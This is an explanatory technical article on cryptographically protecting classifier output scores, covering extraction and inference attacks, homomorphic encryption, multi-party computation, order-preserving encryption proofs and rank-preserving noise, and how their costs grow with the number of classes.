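# Cryptographic protection of machine learning prediction outputs and how its cost grows with the number of classes

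## What a classifier's output reveals and what encryption can hide

A classifier is a machine learning model that assigns an input to one of a fixed number of classes, such as the digits 0 to 9, a set of diagnoses, or the possible next words of a sentence. Companies often run classifiers as paid services that customers query over a network. The answer tends to include more than the chosen class. Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs*, found that services from Google, Amazon, Microsoft and BigML returned high-precision confidence values along with the class. Those values make the model easier to copy and can leak information about its training data.

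Cryptographic protection of prediction outputs is meant to hide a classifier's numerical outputs through encryption while still delivering a usable answer. Most methods have to do some work for each class, so the total work depends on the number of classes, K. K is 10 for handwritten digits and the size of the whole vocabulary for a language model, which picks the next token (a word or a piece of one).

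### From logits to a label

The last layer of a classifier computes one raw number per class, the logit. A function called softmax then turns the K logits into K confidence scores, which are positive and sum to one. Writing z for logits and v for scores, the score of class k is

v_k = exp(z_k) / (exp(z_1) + … + exp(z_K)).

Take three classes with logits 2.0, 1.0 and 0.1. Their exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1.11, which add up to 11.21, and dividing by that sum gives scores of 0.66, 0.24 and 0.10. The argmax is the operation that returns the index of the largest number, here class 1. A service can release any of these quantities, or a part of them:

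| Form of output | What the recipient gets | Numbers per answer |
|---|---|---|
| Logits | 2.0, 1.0, 0.1 | K |
| Confidence scores | 0.66, 0.24, 0.10 | K |
| Top-k, with k = 2 | class 1 at 0.66, class 2 at 0.24 | k scores |
| Label-only | class 1 | no scores |

Softmax removes very little information from the logits. The logarithm of each score equals the logit minus a term that is the same for every class, so subtracting one log-score from another cancels that term and leaves the difference between the two logits. In the example, ln 0.66 − ln 0.24 is 1.01, and the true difference is 1.0. The small error comes from rounding the scores to two decimals. Anyone who has the scores can therefore recover all the logits, up to one constant added to every class. *Feature Inference Attack on Model Predictions in Vertical Federated Learning* (Luo, Wu and colleagues, 2020) bases an attack on this cancellation.

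Softmax also preserves the order of the classes, so the logits and the scores have the same argmax. A protected system can therefore skip softmax without losing accuracy, but it then outputs logits, which reveal slightly more than scores do.

In *Model Inversion Attacks that Exploit Confidence Information and Basic Countermeasures*, Fredrikson, Jha and Ristenpart split a classifier into two functions, one that computes the confidences and a selection function that picks a label from them. They found that services commonly returned the results of both. The split is useful for thinking about encryption because what encryption can hide depends on whether decryption happens before or after the selection.

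### What an attacker does with the numbers

Model extraction means rebuilding a model, or a close copy of it, from its answers to queries. The attacker treats each score as an equation in the model's unknown weights and collects enough equations to solve for them. Extraction can also work from labels alone, but Tramèr and colleagues needed up to 100 times more queries without the scores.

Membership inference means deciding whether a given record was in the model's training data. Models often behave differently on records from their training set, and Shokri, Stronati and colleagues (2016), in *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models*, trained a second model to detect this difference using the full vector of scores and the record's true class. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, describes an attack that takes less computation and needs only one score. It computes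 the model's loss on the record and guesses "member" if the loss falls below a threshold. If class 1 is the right answer in the example, the usual loss for classifiers is −ln 0.66, or 0.42. NIST also lists membership attacks that use only the predicted label.

In model inversion, the attacker recovers what a class looks like, or a sensitive attribute of an input. Fredrikson and colleagues started with a person's name and access to a face recognition system, then searched for the image that maximised the confidence returned for that name. The search needs the score of that one class, read repeatedly as it rises. The result is a likeness of the class, which NIST distinguishes from an actual training record.

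Feature inference means reconstructing another party's private input features from the prediction output. The attack targets the new record being classified, so the victim need not have been in the training data. It uses the differences between log-scores.

### When organisations share a prediction

Federated learning lets several organisations train a model together without pooling their data. In vertical federated learning, the organisations hold different features of the same people. Luo and colleagues give the example of a bank that knows an applicant's age and income and a Fintech company that knows the applicant's deposits and online shopping habits. The two jointly compute whether to approve a credit card. The bank, which also holds the true outcomes used in training, is the active party, and the Fintech company is a passive party. When a new application arrives, the bank sends a request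 with the applicant's identifier, both sides feed in their features, and the bank receives the confidence scores.

Luo and colleagues assume that the parties run a secure protocol that reveals only the final scores, and that the bank knows the trained model's weights because it needs them to justify its decisions. If the model is linear and has K classes, the log-score gap between each pair of neighbouring classes gives one linear equation, so the bank has K − 1 equations whose only unknowns are the Fintech company's features. With two classes, approve and refuse, the bank has one equation for two unknown features and cannot solve it. A third class, "refer to a human", gives the bank a second equation, and if the two equations are independent, it can calculate the applicant's deposits and shopping habits exactly. A larger K thus makes the scores more revealing and increases the resources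 needed to protect them.

The attack is mathematically sound, but the setting it applies to remains rare. Luo and colleagues described vertical federated learning as effective in many real applications, whereas the survey *Vertical Federated Learning in Practice* (2025) found that very few such systems had been deployed.

Withholding the scores also protects less than the algebra suggests. In *Privacy Against Agnostic Inference Attacks in Vertical Federated Learning* (2023), the active party estimated the scores instead of receiving them, and on three of the datasets its reconstructions were close to those it made with the exact scores. The attack depends on knowing the weights that the model applies to the other party's features, and changing or hiding the output does not remove that knowledge.

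### Computing on numbers nobody can read

Homomorphic encryption (HE) allows computation on ciphertexts without decrypting them. *Fully Homomorphic Encryption for Statistical Modeling* (Narasimhan, 2026) separates three roles: generating keys, encrypting data, and computing. The computing party gets evaluation keys, which permit operations such as multiplication but not decryption. Only the holder of the secret key can read a result. Two families of schemes recur in work on classifier outputs, CKKS and TFHE. CKKS does approximate arithmetic on real numbers and packs thousands of them into one ciphertext. Each multiplication uses up one of a fixed number of levels, so the designer has to know the multiplicative depth, which is the longest chain of successive multiplications in the computation. When the levels run out, a computationally intensive operation called bootstrapping refreshes the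 ciphertext. TFHE works on bits or other small values and bootstraps as it goes, so depth is no longer the limit. Under either scheme, the computing party cannot see which of two encrypted scores is larger, so finding the top class takes far more computation than the single pass over a list that unencrypted scores require.

Secure multi-party computation (MPC) lets several parties compute a result jointly without showing each other their inputs. One common technique is secret sharing. To hide the number 20, one party could receive a random number below 100, say 57, and the other 63. The shares add up to 120, which is 20 after dropping multiples of 100, and neither share alone reveals anything about the secret. If each party doubles its share and drops the hundreds, they hold 14 and 26, which add up to 40. The parties can add secrets or multiply them by public constants in this way without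 exchanging messages, but they must exchange messages to multiply two secrets or compare them. *Towards Practical Secure Neural Network Inference*, a survey by Mann, Weinert and colleagues of secure inference (running a model on encrypted or secret-shared inputs), also describes garbled circuits, in which one party encrypts a logical circuit and the other evaluates it gate by gate. This keeps the number of exchanges constant but can require sending a lot of data.

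Most of the surveyed systems assume honest-but-curious parties, who follow the protocol but try to learn whatever they can from the messages they receive.

### Who holds the key

Published designs for encrypting a classifier's scores fall into three arrangements, which differ in who can decrypt the scores and therefore in whom they protect.

The standard arrangement in encrypted inference is a *user-held key*. The customer encrypts the input, the provider runs the model on the ciphertext, and the customer decrypts the result. The provider learns neither the input nor the scores, but the customer can read every score.

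Encrypting the inputs and scores does not stop a customer from copying the model. Suppose a provider wants to keep secret the three coefficients of a two-class model whose logit is 2x₁ − x₂ + 0.5. A customer encrypts and sends the inputs (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1), then decrypts first-class scores of 0.622, 0.924 and 0.378. With two classes, a score p has the logit ln(p / (1 − p)), so the customer computes logits of 0.50, 2.50 and −0.50. The first is the constant term, and subtracting it from the other two gives the weights, 2 and −1. The customer now has all three coefficients, and could have obtained them the same way from an unencrypted service.

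The number of queries this attack needs grows linearly with the number of features. Tramèr and colleagues show that d + 1 random queries are enough, with high probability, to recover a logistic regression on d features. *HE-OFT* (Kanpak, Sav and Küpçü, 2026) makes the same point about a linear classification layer on top of a public pretrained network, where a layer that reads 768 features can be recovered from 769 answers. Larger networks take more queries, but encryption does not increase the number. Encryption may even help the attacker, because NIST lists detecting suspicious queries as one defence against extraction, and a provider that cannot read the queries can only count them.

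Designers of encrypted inference systems know that outputs can reveal information about the model, but they mostly leave this out of scope. The threat model of *Cerium* (2025), a framework for encrypted inference on several graphics processors, excludes model stealing because the client receives the outputs. *EI-DDLGN* (2026), which runs networks of logic gates under TFHE, protects the client's input but assumes that the server knows the model and does not promise to keep it confidential. Mann and colleagues call extraction, inversion and membership inference an intrinsic problem of offering predictions as a service, whatever technique secures the computation, and report that most work on secure inference does not address it. Leaving these attacks out of scope is reasonable as long as readers do not assume that encrypted inference protects the model.

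With a *service-held key*, a provider, or a coordinator acting for several organisations, computes the scores and releases them only in disguised form. The relevant method here is order-preserving encryption (OPE), whose ciphertexts sort in the same order as the values they hide. The scores 0.66, 0.24 and 0.10 might be released as 9,120, 4,871 and 2,056. The recipient can see that class 1 scored highest without seeing the score itself or needing a key. *PRIVEE* (Madabushi, Ali and colleagues, 2025) studies this arrangement for vertical federated learning. In its design, a coordinator combines the parties' contributions into scores and releases altered ones to the active party. The paper's own method is order-preserving noise, a random distortion that leaves the ranking unchanged and uses no encryption. The paper tests this method against several others, including OPE.

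Here the recipient doesn't see the exact scores but still gets the full ranking. With 10 classes there are 3,628,800 possible orders, so a ranking can carry up to about 22 bits, while a label carries at most 3.3. Nothing is hidden from the coordinator, and Madabushi and colleagues state that they trust it to be honest. Narasimhan notes that when a single party can decrypt, a promise that it decrypts only the aggregate describes what the software does, and the cryptography does not prevent it from decrypting more. Trusting the coordinator avoids the computationally demanding step of comparing ciphertexts under HE, because the coordinator works on readable scores and encrypts them at the end.

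The third arrangement is *encrypted selection*, in which the system takes the argmax while the scores are still encrypted and only the label is ever decrypted. In HE-OFT, a recent example, several organisations jointly own a classification layer that exists only as a ciphertext, and none of them holds the decryption key alone. To classify an input, an organisation computes its features, encrypts them and sends them to a server, which applies the encrypted layer and selects the top class under CKKS. A quorum of the organisations then converts the encrypted label so that only the organisation that asked can decrypt it. The server learns neither the features nor the label, and the organisation that asked sees no scores. Kanpak and colleagues chose this design because of the d + 1 attack. They add that the last layer of a text-generating model has the same linear form, though they evaluated only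 classification.

MPC can produce the same result without any single key. The parties hold shares of the scores, run the comparison on those shares, and reconstruct only the label. If they instead reconstruct the scores for the client, the protocol has the same weakness as a user-held key.

Encrypted selection still reveals the label, so an attacker who makes enough queries can extract a model from the labels. HE-OFT therefore limits each client to a fixed number of queries. Kanpak and colleagues also prove that their setting requires an honest server, because a dishonest one could submit a row of the secret layer for decryption in place of a label, and the organisations could not tell the difference.

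A protocol can also decrypt more than its stated output. Narasimhan describes a retrieval protocol that returns the top-k matches to a query but decrypts every candidate's score to rank the candidates, so whoever does the ranking sees all the scores.

### Measuring the cost

Latency, the time from request to answer, is the most quoted figure, but it is easy to misread. Some MPC systems do part of the work before the input arrives, and Mann and colleagues found that papers differ on whether they count this offline phase. Other systems process many inputs in one batch, and the reported average time per input can be small even when each customer waits a long time.

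Bytes sent and rounds apply mainly to interactive protocols. A round is one exchange of messages in which a party has to wait for a reply. The cloud experiments that Mann and colleagues surveyed had a ping time of around 60 milliseconds between regions and under 1 millisecond within one. Excluding computation, a protocol with ten rounds therefore spends about 0.6 seconds waiting between regions and less than a hundredth of a second within one. Bandwidth between regions was roughly 9 to 70 megabytes per second, so sending 1 gigabyte takes between about 14 seconds and nearly two minutes.

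The growth exponent e describes how time changes with the number of classes, K. If time grows as K^e, ten times as many classes take 10^e times as long, so e is the base-10 logarithm of that time ratio. With ten times as many classes, an exponent of 0.5 means the time grows about threefold, 1 means tenfold, and 2 means a hundredfold.

Madabushi and colleagues timed OPE on randomly generated scores, separately from any model. It took 17.2 milliseconds for 10 classes, 52.5 for 100, 463.5 for 1,000 and 6.95 seconds for 10,000. Successive tenfold increases in the number of classes multiplied the time by 3.05, 8.83 and 15.0, which gives growth exponents of 0.48, 0.95 and 1.18. Because the exponent rose with the number of classes in these tests, extrapolating from the step from 10 to 100 classes would badly underestimate the time at 10,000.

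One cause of such drift is time spent on work that does not depend on K, such as setting up keys. For example, a method that takes 10 seconds to start and 0.01 seconds per class would take 10.1, 11, 20 and 110 seconds at 10, 100, 1,000 and 10,000 classes. The exponents measured between successive class counts would be 0.04, 0.26 and 0.74. The time grows linearly with K throughout, but the start-up time hides this at small K. A low exponent measured on a ten-class benchmark is therefore weak evidence about how a method scales to a vocabulary of tens of thousands of tokens.

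## What is proved about order-preserving encryption of scores

Database researchers proposed order-preserving encryption in 2004 so that a company could store encrypted records on a server it did not trust and still search them by range. To find every salary between two limits, the company sends the server both limits encrypted, and the server returns the ciphertexts between them. The original scheme came without a definition of security. *Order-Preserving Symmetric Encryption* (Boldyreva, Chenette and colleagues, 2009) supplied a definition, a construction and a proof. Its results also apply to classifier scores, but a list of K scores differs from a database column in ways that change which theorems matter.

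### A secret increasing function

The scheme encrypts whole numbers from 1 to M as whole numbers from 1 to N, where N is larger than M. The secret key determines one increasing function from the first set to the second. Choosing such a function means choosing which M of the N possible ciphertexts to use, because the smallest must encrypt 1, the next smallest 2, and so on. Boldyreva and colleagues picture a bin of N balls, M of them black. Someone draws the balls one at a time, and whenever the y-th ball drawn is black, y becomes the ciphertext of the next unused plaintext.

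Writing out the whole function would take too long for a large M, so the algorithm computes only the part it needs. It first draws at random how many plaintexts have ciphertexts at or below the midpoint of the range. This number follows the hypergeometric distribution, which describes how many black balls turn up in a sample of a given size drawn without replacement. The draw determines which half of the range contains the wanted ciphertext, and the algorithm repeats the procedure in that half. Once a single plaintext remains, the algorithm picks its ciphertext at random from what is left of the range.

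Take the scores 0.66, 0.24 and 0.10 again, written as the percentages 66, 24 and 10, with M = 100 and N = 1,024. Encrypting 66 might go as follows, where the last column comes from random draws of a typical size:

| Step | Plaintexts left | Ciphertexts left | Midpoint | Largest plaintext at or below the midpoint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1–100 | 1–1,024 | 512 | 47 |
| 2 | 48–100 | 513–1,024 | 768 | 75 |
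| 3 | 48–75 | 513–768 | 640 | 60 |
| 4 | 61–75 | 641–768 | 704 | 67 |
| 5 | 61–67 | 641–704 | 672 | 64 |
| 6 | 65–67 | 673–704 | 688 | 65 |
| 7 | 66–67 | 689–704 | 696 | 66 |

The only plaintext left is 66, and the algorithm picks 693 from the remaining ciphertexts, 689 to 696. Encrypting 24 starts from the same first draw, 47, and moves into the lower half. After similar draws, 24 encrypts to 238 and 10 to 117.

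The draws have to come out the same every time, because a different first draw for 24 could break the order. The scheme generates the randomness for each draw from the secret key and the current limits, using a block cipher such as AES, so whoever holds the key gets 47 again at step 1 and the scheme doesn't have to store the draws.

Each step halves the range, so one score takes at most log₂ N + 1 steps, which is 11 in the example. K scores therefore take at most K × (log₂ N + 1) steps. With N = 2³², the limit is 330 steps for 10 classes and 330,000 for 10,000 classes. Boldyreva and colleagues also prove that the average is at most 5 log₂ M + 12 steps per score, which is a tighter limit only when N is vastly larger than M.

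The total number of steps is linear in K if M and N stay fixed, but a system that preserves the full ranking may have to increase them. K different non-negative whole numbers add up to at least K(K − 1)/2, so if the scores are whole numbers that add up to M and no two may tie, M must be at least about 500,000 for 1,000 classes and 50 million for 10,000. The number of steps per score grows only logarithmically with M and N, so the total grows as K log K. With N kept at eight times M, going from 1,000 to 10,000 classes multiplies the steps by about 13 instead of 10, which may explain part of the fifteenfold rise that Madabushi and colleagues timed.

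### How much a random increasing function gives away

Boldyreva and colleagues prove that an attacker who can request encryptions and decryptions cannot tell their scheme from a truly random increasing function without breaking the block cipher. The proof allows for a small error because the sampling algorithm is exact only with infinitely precise arithmetic. Their 2009 paper did not establish what a random increasing function itself reveals, and they wanted that question answered before anyone considered the scheme for practical use.

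In the example, multiplying the three ciphertexts by 100/1,024 gives 67.7, 23.2 and 11.4, which are close to the true values of 66, 24 and 10. This happens because a random choice of M points out of N spreads them fairly evenly, so the encryption function stays close to a straight line.

Boldyreva, Chenette and O'Neill (2011), in *Order-Preserving Encryption Revisited*, showed how closely an attacker can estimate a plaintext from its ciphertext. The attacker scales the ciphertext down to the plaintext range and names a window of about b√M consecutive plaintexts around the result, where M is the number of possible plaintexts. The true plaintext lies in that window with probability at least 1 − 2e^(−b²/2), which is 99.9% for b = 4. Their theorem assumes plaintexts chosen uniformly at random, which scores are not, but the tail bound behind it holds for each plaintext separately, so the attack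 also works on scores.

| How the system writes scores | M | Window for b = 4 | Share of the scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole percentages | 100 | 41 values | 41% |
| Four decimals | 10,000 | 401 values | 4% |
| Six decimals | 1,000,000 | 4,001 values | 0.4% |

Without the key, someone who sees the ciphertext of a six-decimal score can usually estimate the score to within about 0.002. The attacker needs M and N, but these are parameters of the scheme, not secrets. Boldyreva and colleagues consider it sufficient for N to be a constant multiple of M, at least seven, and say that increasing N further helps very little. Coarser scores help, but they produce more ties.

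The 2011 paper also proves that an attacker who sees the ciphertexts of z random plaintexts recovers one of them exactly with probability below 9z/√(M − z + 1), where M is the number of possible plaintexts. With M = 2⁸⁰ and a single ciphertext, the bound is about one in a hundred billion. The bound is much weaker for score lists. With a million possible values, it is 9% for 10 classes, and from 112 classes upwards it exceeds 1 and guarantees nothing. Since scores are not uniformly distributed, the theorem doesn't strictly cover them even when the bound is small.

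Boldyreva and colleagues also suggest adding a secret offset to every plaintext before encryption, wrapping round from M to 1. This hides where the values lie but not the distances between them, and an attacker who knows one plaintext with its ciphertext can undo the offset. Range queries still work after a small change, but the highest score may wrap round and become one of the lowest, so the largest ciphertext may no longer belong to the predicted class.

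### Hiding everything except the order

Ideally, the ciphertexts would reveal only the order of the plaintexts. Cryptographers express this as a game in which the attacker submits two lists with the same order, receives the encryption of one of them, and guesses which it was. The scheme is secure if no efficient attacker does noticeably better than chance.

In the 2009 paper, Boldyreva and colleagues prove that no practical scheme can pass this test if, like ordinary schemes, it encrypts each value from the key alone. Their attacker picks a random m, submits the lists (1, m, m + 1) and (m, m + 1, M), and compares the two gaps between the ciphertexts to see whether the small step comes last or first. To defeat this attacker, a scheme must, for most values of m, make the jump from m to m + 1 at least as large as the whole distance from 1 to m or from m + 1 to M. Each such jump at least doubles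 the distance covered so far, so a scheme with k jumps needs at least 2ᵏ possible ciphertexts. Hiding percentages would take ciphertexts nearly 100 bits long, and hiding six-decimal scores would take nearly a million bits for each class.

Popa, Li and Zeldovich, in *An Ideal-Security Protocol for Order-Preserving Encoding* (2013), avoided the problem by letting ciphertexts change. Their server stores conventionally encrypted values in a binary search tree, with smaller values to the left and larger ones to the right. To add a value, the client fetches the ciphertext at the root, decrypts it and tells the server to go left or right. They repeat this at each node until they reach an empty place. The order-preserving code is the path to that place, with 0 for left and 1 for right, followed by a 1 and enough zeros to reach a fixed length.

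Suppose the client inserts 10 and then 24, with three-bit codes. The root, 10, has an empty path and gets the code 100, or 4, while 24 gets 110, or 6. Inserting 66 would turn the tree into a chain, so the server rebalances it with 24 at the root. The codes of 10, 24 and 66 are now 2, 4 and 6, so the rebalancing has changed the codes of both 10 and 24.

The security proof uses the fact that the server sees only left and right turns, which are identical for any two lists with the same order. Popa and colleagues also prove that the codes have to change. A scheme that can't revise its ciphertexts or get the later values in advance needs impractically long ciphertexts, even if it stores earlier values and exchanges messages with the server. The client's work per value grows with the logarithm of the number of stored values. In their tests, the scheme ran 10 to 100 times faster than the 2009 one.

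Neither impossibility result applies to a finished list of scores, because a coordinator has all K scores before it releases any. It can sort them and send the ranks, so 66, 24 and 10 become 3, 2 and 1. Boldyreva and colleagues proved in 2011 that, when the data are known in advance, attaching each value's rank to its conventional ciphertext reveals only the order. Kerschbaum (2015), in *Frequency-Hiding Order-Preserving Encryption*, calls the order itself the simplest order-preserving scheme.

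For a single prediction, the 2009 construction takes more computation than sorting the scores and reveals more. Unlike sorting, it lets the recipient compare scores from different predictions made under the same key, but this is a further leak if the aim is to withhold the scores. A service that needs to decrypt the scores later can attach conventional ciphertexts to the ranks, as in the 2011 scheme.

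### When values repeat

Deterministic encryption turns equal plaintexts into equal ciphertexts, so anyone who reads an encrypted column can count how often each value occurs. In a score list, the classes most likely to tie are those whose scores round to zero. Kerschbaum describes a worse case, in which every possible value occurs in the column at least once. The attacker sorts the distinct ciphertexts and the possible values, then matches the two lists one to one. For a gender column containing "female" and "male", alphabetical order is enough to decrypt everything.

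Frequency-hiding schemes give a repeated value a new ciphertext each time it occurs and break ties at random. For example, the entries for two women and two men might be encrypted as 1, 2, 3 and 4, and a search for women then covers the range from 1 to 2. Kerschbaum calls the resulting permutation a randomized order. His scheme requires the client to store information about earlier values, and he compressed this information to as little as a fifteenth of the size of the plaintext data.

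His definition of security uses two lists that share at least one randomized order, and the attacker again has to guess which of them a ciphertext list encrypts. Maffei, Reinert and Schröder proved in *On the Security of Frequency-Hiding Order-Preserving Encryption* (2017) that no order-preserving scheme can satisfy the natural reading of this definition. For example, the list (5, 5) shares one randomized order with (5, 6) and the opposite order with (6, 5). The ciphertexts of (5, 5) would have to rise practically every time to be indistinguishable from those of (5, 6), and fall practically every time to be indistinguishable from those of (6, 5).

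Maffei and colleagues corrected the definition and proved that a slightly modified version of Kerschbaum's scheme satisfies it. *Strengthening Order Preserving Encryption with Differential Privacy* (Roy Chowdhury, Ding and colleagues, 2020) uses a corrected game of this kind, in which the encryption algorithm receives the randomized order as an input. The challenger picks one order consistent with both lists, so how ties are broken no longer distinguishes them.

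A proof about this game covers only what the game includes. *Frequency-revealing attacks against Frequency-hiding Order-preserving Encryption* (Cao, Liu and colleagues, 2023) showed that existing schemes leak frequencies through the uneven spacing of the ciphertexts and the order in which the client inserted them.

### Attacks that work with the order alone

Even a scheme that reveals only the order of the values can fail if the attacker knows roughly how they are distributed. *Data Inference from Encrypted Databases* (Pan, Efrat and colleagues, 2020) describes this attack on a single column. The attacker has the encrypted column and an unencrypted dataset of the same kind, such as the ages of patients at another hospital. If 30% of the encrypted entries are at or below a certain ciphertext, and 30% of the patients in the unencrypted dataset are 27 or younger, the attacker guesses that the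 ciphertext stands for 27.

The attacker does this for the whole column at once, scoring each possible pairing by how closely the two cumulative percentages agree and looking for the set of pairings with the best total. The pairings must preserve order, so a larger ciphertext is never paired with a lower age than a smaller ciphertext is. Dynamic programming finds the best set in time proportional to the product of the sizes of the two datasets. One of the attacks that Pan and colleagues review targeted the age column of an encrypted medical database.

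Stronger order-preserving encryption does not prevent these attacks. *POPE*, a paper on a partially ordered encoding, notes that the constructions of Popa and of Kerschbaum remain vulnerable. *Leakage-Abuse Attacks against Order-Revealing Encryption* (Grubbs, Sekniqi and colleagues, 2016) reports the first attack on Kerschbaum's frequency-hiding scheme. The attack recovers frequently occurring plaintexts most of the time.

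For the attacks to work, the other dataset has to resemble the encrypted one, and the column should be dense, meaning that most possible values occur in it. Ages are dense, but locations are usually sparse, and matching one coordinate at a time leaves many candidates for each ciphertext.

When each score has a million possible values, one prediction's scores cover very few of them, so matching works poorly. But if the coordinator uses the same key for every prediction, the recipient collects many ciphertexts produced by the same increasing function. Using a fresh key for each prediction, or sending ranks instead, prevents this. The other condition is easier to meet for scores than for salaries, because anyone can train a similar classifier on public data and record its typical largest, second largest and third largest scores.

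### What a ranking says about the scores

The recipient has some of this knowledge without training anything, because confidence scores sum to one. The i-th largest score is at most 1/i, since the i scores at least that large cannot add up to more than one. In a three-class example, the recipient can tell from the order alone that the top score is between 1/3 and 1, the second between 0 and 1/2, and the third between 0 and 1/3. With 1,000 classes, the 900 classes ranked 101st or lower each have a score below 0.01.

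A recipient who assumes a distribution can also estimate each score. If all lists of K scores that sum to one are equally likely, the expected value of the i-th largest is (1/i + 1/(i+1) + … + 1/K)/K. For three classes this gives 0.61, 0.28 and 0.11, against true scores of 0.66, 0.24 and 0.10. These estimates are close partly by luck. A confident classifier often gives its top class a score near one, and for such a model the equal-likelihood assumption gives poor estimates.

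The order itself can also carry far more information than a label. A ranking of K classes holds at most log₂(K!) bits, which is about 22 bits for 10 classes, 525 for 100 and 8,529 for 1,000. This maximum grows somewhat faster than K. A label holds at most log₂ K bits, which is about 10 bits for 1,000 classes.

How much of that capacity an attacker can use depends on what the attacker wants. In the feature inference attack of Luo and colleagues, the gap between the logarithms of two scores gives a linear equation in the other party's features. A ranking gives only the sign of each gap, so each equation becomes an inequality. If there are two unknown features, each pair of classes corresponds to a line in the plane on which the two classes tie. The ranking reveals which side of every line the applicant is on. The lines divide the plane into regions, and L lines create at most 1 + L + L(L −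 1)/2 of them, which limits what the ranking can reveal about those two features:

| Classes | Label, at most | Any ranking, at most | Ranking of a linear model with two unknown features, at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.3 bits | 22 bits | 10 bits |
| 100 | 6.6 bits | 525 bits | 24 bits |
| 1,000 | 10 bits | 8,529 bits | 37 bits |

The last column grows much more slowly than the one before it, but 37 bits can still specify each of two features to about five significant digits if the regions are small and evenly spread. With many classes, withholding the exact scores may therefore add little protection for a linear model. Madabushi and colleagues tested OPE against feature inference on neural networks, whose boundaries are not straight lines, so this count does not apply.

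### Adding noise before encryption

Because order alone can reveal so much, Roy Chowdhury and colleagues add noise to the order itself. They use differential privacy, which limits how much the probability of any output can change when one input changes. In their version, the probability of any given output differs between inputs x and x′ by a factor of at most e^(ε|x − x′|), where a smaller ε gives more privacy. This makes nearby values harder to tell apart than distant ones.

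The scheme divides the domain into numbered intervals. A randomized step replaces each value with an interval number, usually the right one, and the scheme then encrypts that number with order-preserving encryption (OPE). Even if the encryption reveals the complete order, the attacker has only noisy interval numbers, and no calculation on them can weaken the randomized step's differential privacy guarantee. The guarantee holds whatever other dataset the attacker has, which none of the proofs about OPE alone establish.

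For ages with ε = 0.1, Roy Chowdhury and colleagues say that no inference attack on a snapshot of the database can distinguish two values at most eight years apart. Under the definition, replacing one such value with the other changes the probability of an output by a factor of at most e^0.8, or about 2.2. The scheme makes range queries less accurate. With ε = 1, on a dataset of about 732,000 records and a domain of about 18,000 values, they missed around 4 in every 10,000 correct records.

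Those experiments measured range queries, and finding the top class is a harder test of the method. The privacy guarantee, however, carries over well to a list of scores. If each score gets its own independent noise, the factors multiply, so the guarantee depends on the total difference between two lists. Two lists of percentages differ by at most 200 points in total, however many classes there are, so the worst-case guarantee for a whole list does not weaken as K grows.

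Accuracy does get worse as the number of classes grows. Suppose the top score is 66% and ε is 0.1 per percentage point. Under the definition, the probability that a class with a score of zero receives the same interval number as the top class must be at least e^(−6.6), or 1/735, of the probability that the top class receives it. If the top class nearly always gets its proper number, then with 10 classes the chance that another class matches it can be as low as about 1%. With 1,000 classes, at least 1.4 others match it on average, and the recipient can no longer tell which class scored highest.

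Doubling ε to 0.2 lowers that minimum average to about 0.002 for 1,000 classes, although a real mechanism may do worse. But the probability of an output can then differ by a factor of 7.4, instead of 2.7, between scores ten points apart. Madabushi and colleagues mention the scheme among defences for released scores, but the OPE they tested had no such noise, so their results don't show how much accuracy a classifier would lose with it.

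## What is proved about order-preserving noise

Random noise, like OPE, can disguise the size of each score while keeping the ranking, if the amount added to each score depends on its rank. The coordinator then needs no key. Madabushi and colleagues built their PRIVEE defence on this idea. In an earlier version of their paper, they named the two variants PRIVEE-DP and PRIVEE-DP++, after differential privacy. In the current version, they call them PRIVEE-U and PRIVEE-U+ and state that the method offers no differential privacy guarantee.

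### Noise tied to rank

PRIVEE-U takes a list of K scores and two settings, C and ρ. The coordinator then does the following:

1. Compute the noise scale σ = C/ρ, so that a smaller ρ means more noise.
2. Rank the scores and split the range from 0 to 1 into K equal intervals.
3. Assign the lowest interval to the lowest score, the next interval to the next score, and so on up to the top score.
4. Draw a random number u for each class, uniformly from that class's interval.
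5. Multiply each score by 1 + σu, subtract 2/K from every result, and release the list.

The authors set C = 0.48 after a grid search for a value that made their attacks fail and let ρ adjust the strength smoothly. With ρ = 0.1, σ is 4.8. The scores 0.66, 0.24 and 0.10 might then come out like this:

| Class | Score | Interval | Draw u | 1 + 4.8u | Released value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.66 | 0.67 to 1 | 0.80 | 4.84 | 2.53 |
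| 2 | 0.24 | 0.33 to 0.67 | 0.50 | 3.40 | 0.15 |
| 3 | 0.10 | 0 to 0.33 | 0.20 | 1.96 | −0.47 |

The noise cannot change the order of the scores. A higher score draws its multiplier from a higher interval, so both factors in its product are larger, and subtracting the same 2/K from every class preserves the order. Noise that ignores rank can change it, as with the defence that *Boundary-targeted Membership Inference Attacks on Safety Classifiers* (2026) tests, which adds independent Laplace noise to each logit. If the top logit leads every other by five times the noise scale, each of the others has about a 1.2% chance of exceeding it after the noise is added, so on average 0.1 of them do so with 10 classes and 12 with 1,000.

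Because the noise multiplies the scores, a score of exactly zero always comes out as −2/K, which the recipient can recognise. Madabushi and colleagues describe the computation as linear in K, although ranking the scores requires a sort, which grows as K log K. In their timings, the method was about 48 times faster than OPE at 10,000 classes.

The paper presents the subtraction as multiplication by a K × K matrix that preserves distances, meaning that two score lists stay equally far apart after the transformation. The matrix is public, so anyone can undo it by adding 2/K back, and all the protection comes from the noise. The noise, however, means distances are no longer preserved exactly. The paper proves a bound on the distortion that requires 2σ + σ² to be below 1, or σ below about 0.41. With C = 0.48, that requires ρ above 1.16, but the paper's grid search stopped at 0.90. At ρ = 0.1,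 2σ + σ² equals 32.6. At the settings used, the paper therefore proves the abstract's claim about ranking but not its claim that PRIVEE preserves the distances between scores.

PRIVEE-U+ replaces the shared σ with a separate scale σ_j = C/ρ_j for each class. This preserves the order of the scores if a higher-scoring class never has a smaller scale than a lower-scoring one. Otherwise the order can change. With the same draws as in the table, and before the subtraction, a top score of 0.35 with a scale of 0.5 could become 0.49 while a second score of 0.33 with a scale of 4.8 became 1.12. Any class can come first in some prediction, so the coordinator has to assign the scales by rank each time. If the scales were fixed for each class, they would all have to be equal, which would make the scheme the same as PRIVEE-U.

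### What one release leaves uncertain

The released values reveal the ranking, so the recipient knows which interval each draw came from, though not the draw itself. For each class, the recipient adds 2/K to the released value, then divides the sum once by the smallest possible multiplier and once by the largest. Madabushi and colleagues prove that the true score lies between the two results. In the example, with σ = 4.8, the top score must lie between 0.55 and 0.76, the second between 0.19 and 0.31, and the third between 0.08 and 0.20.

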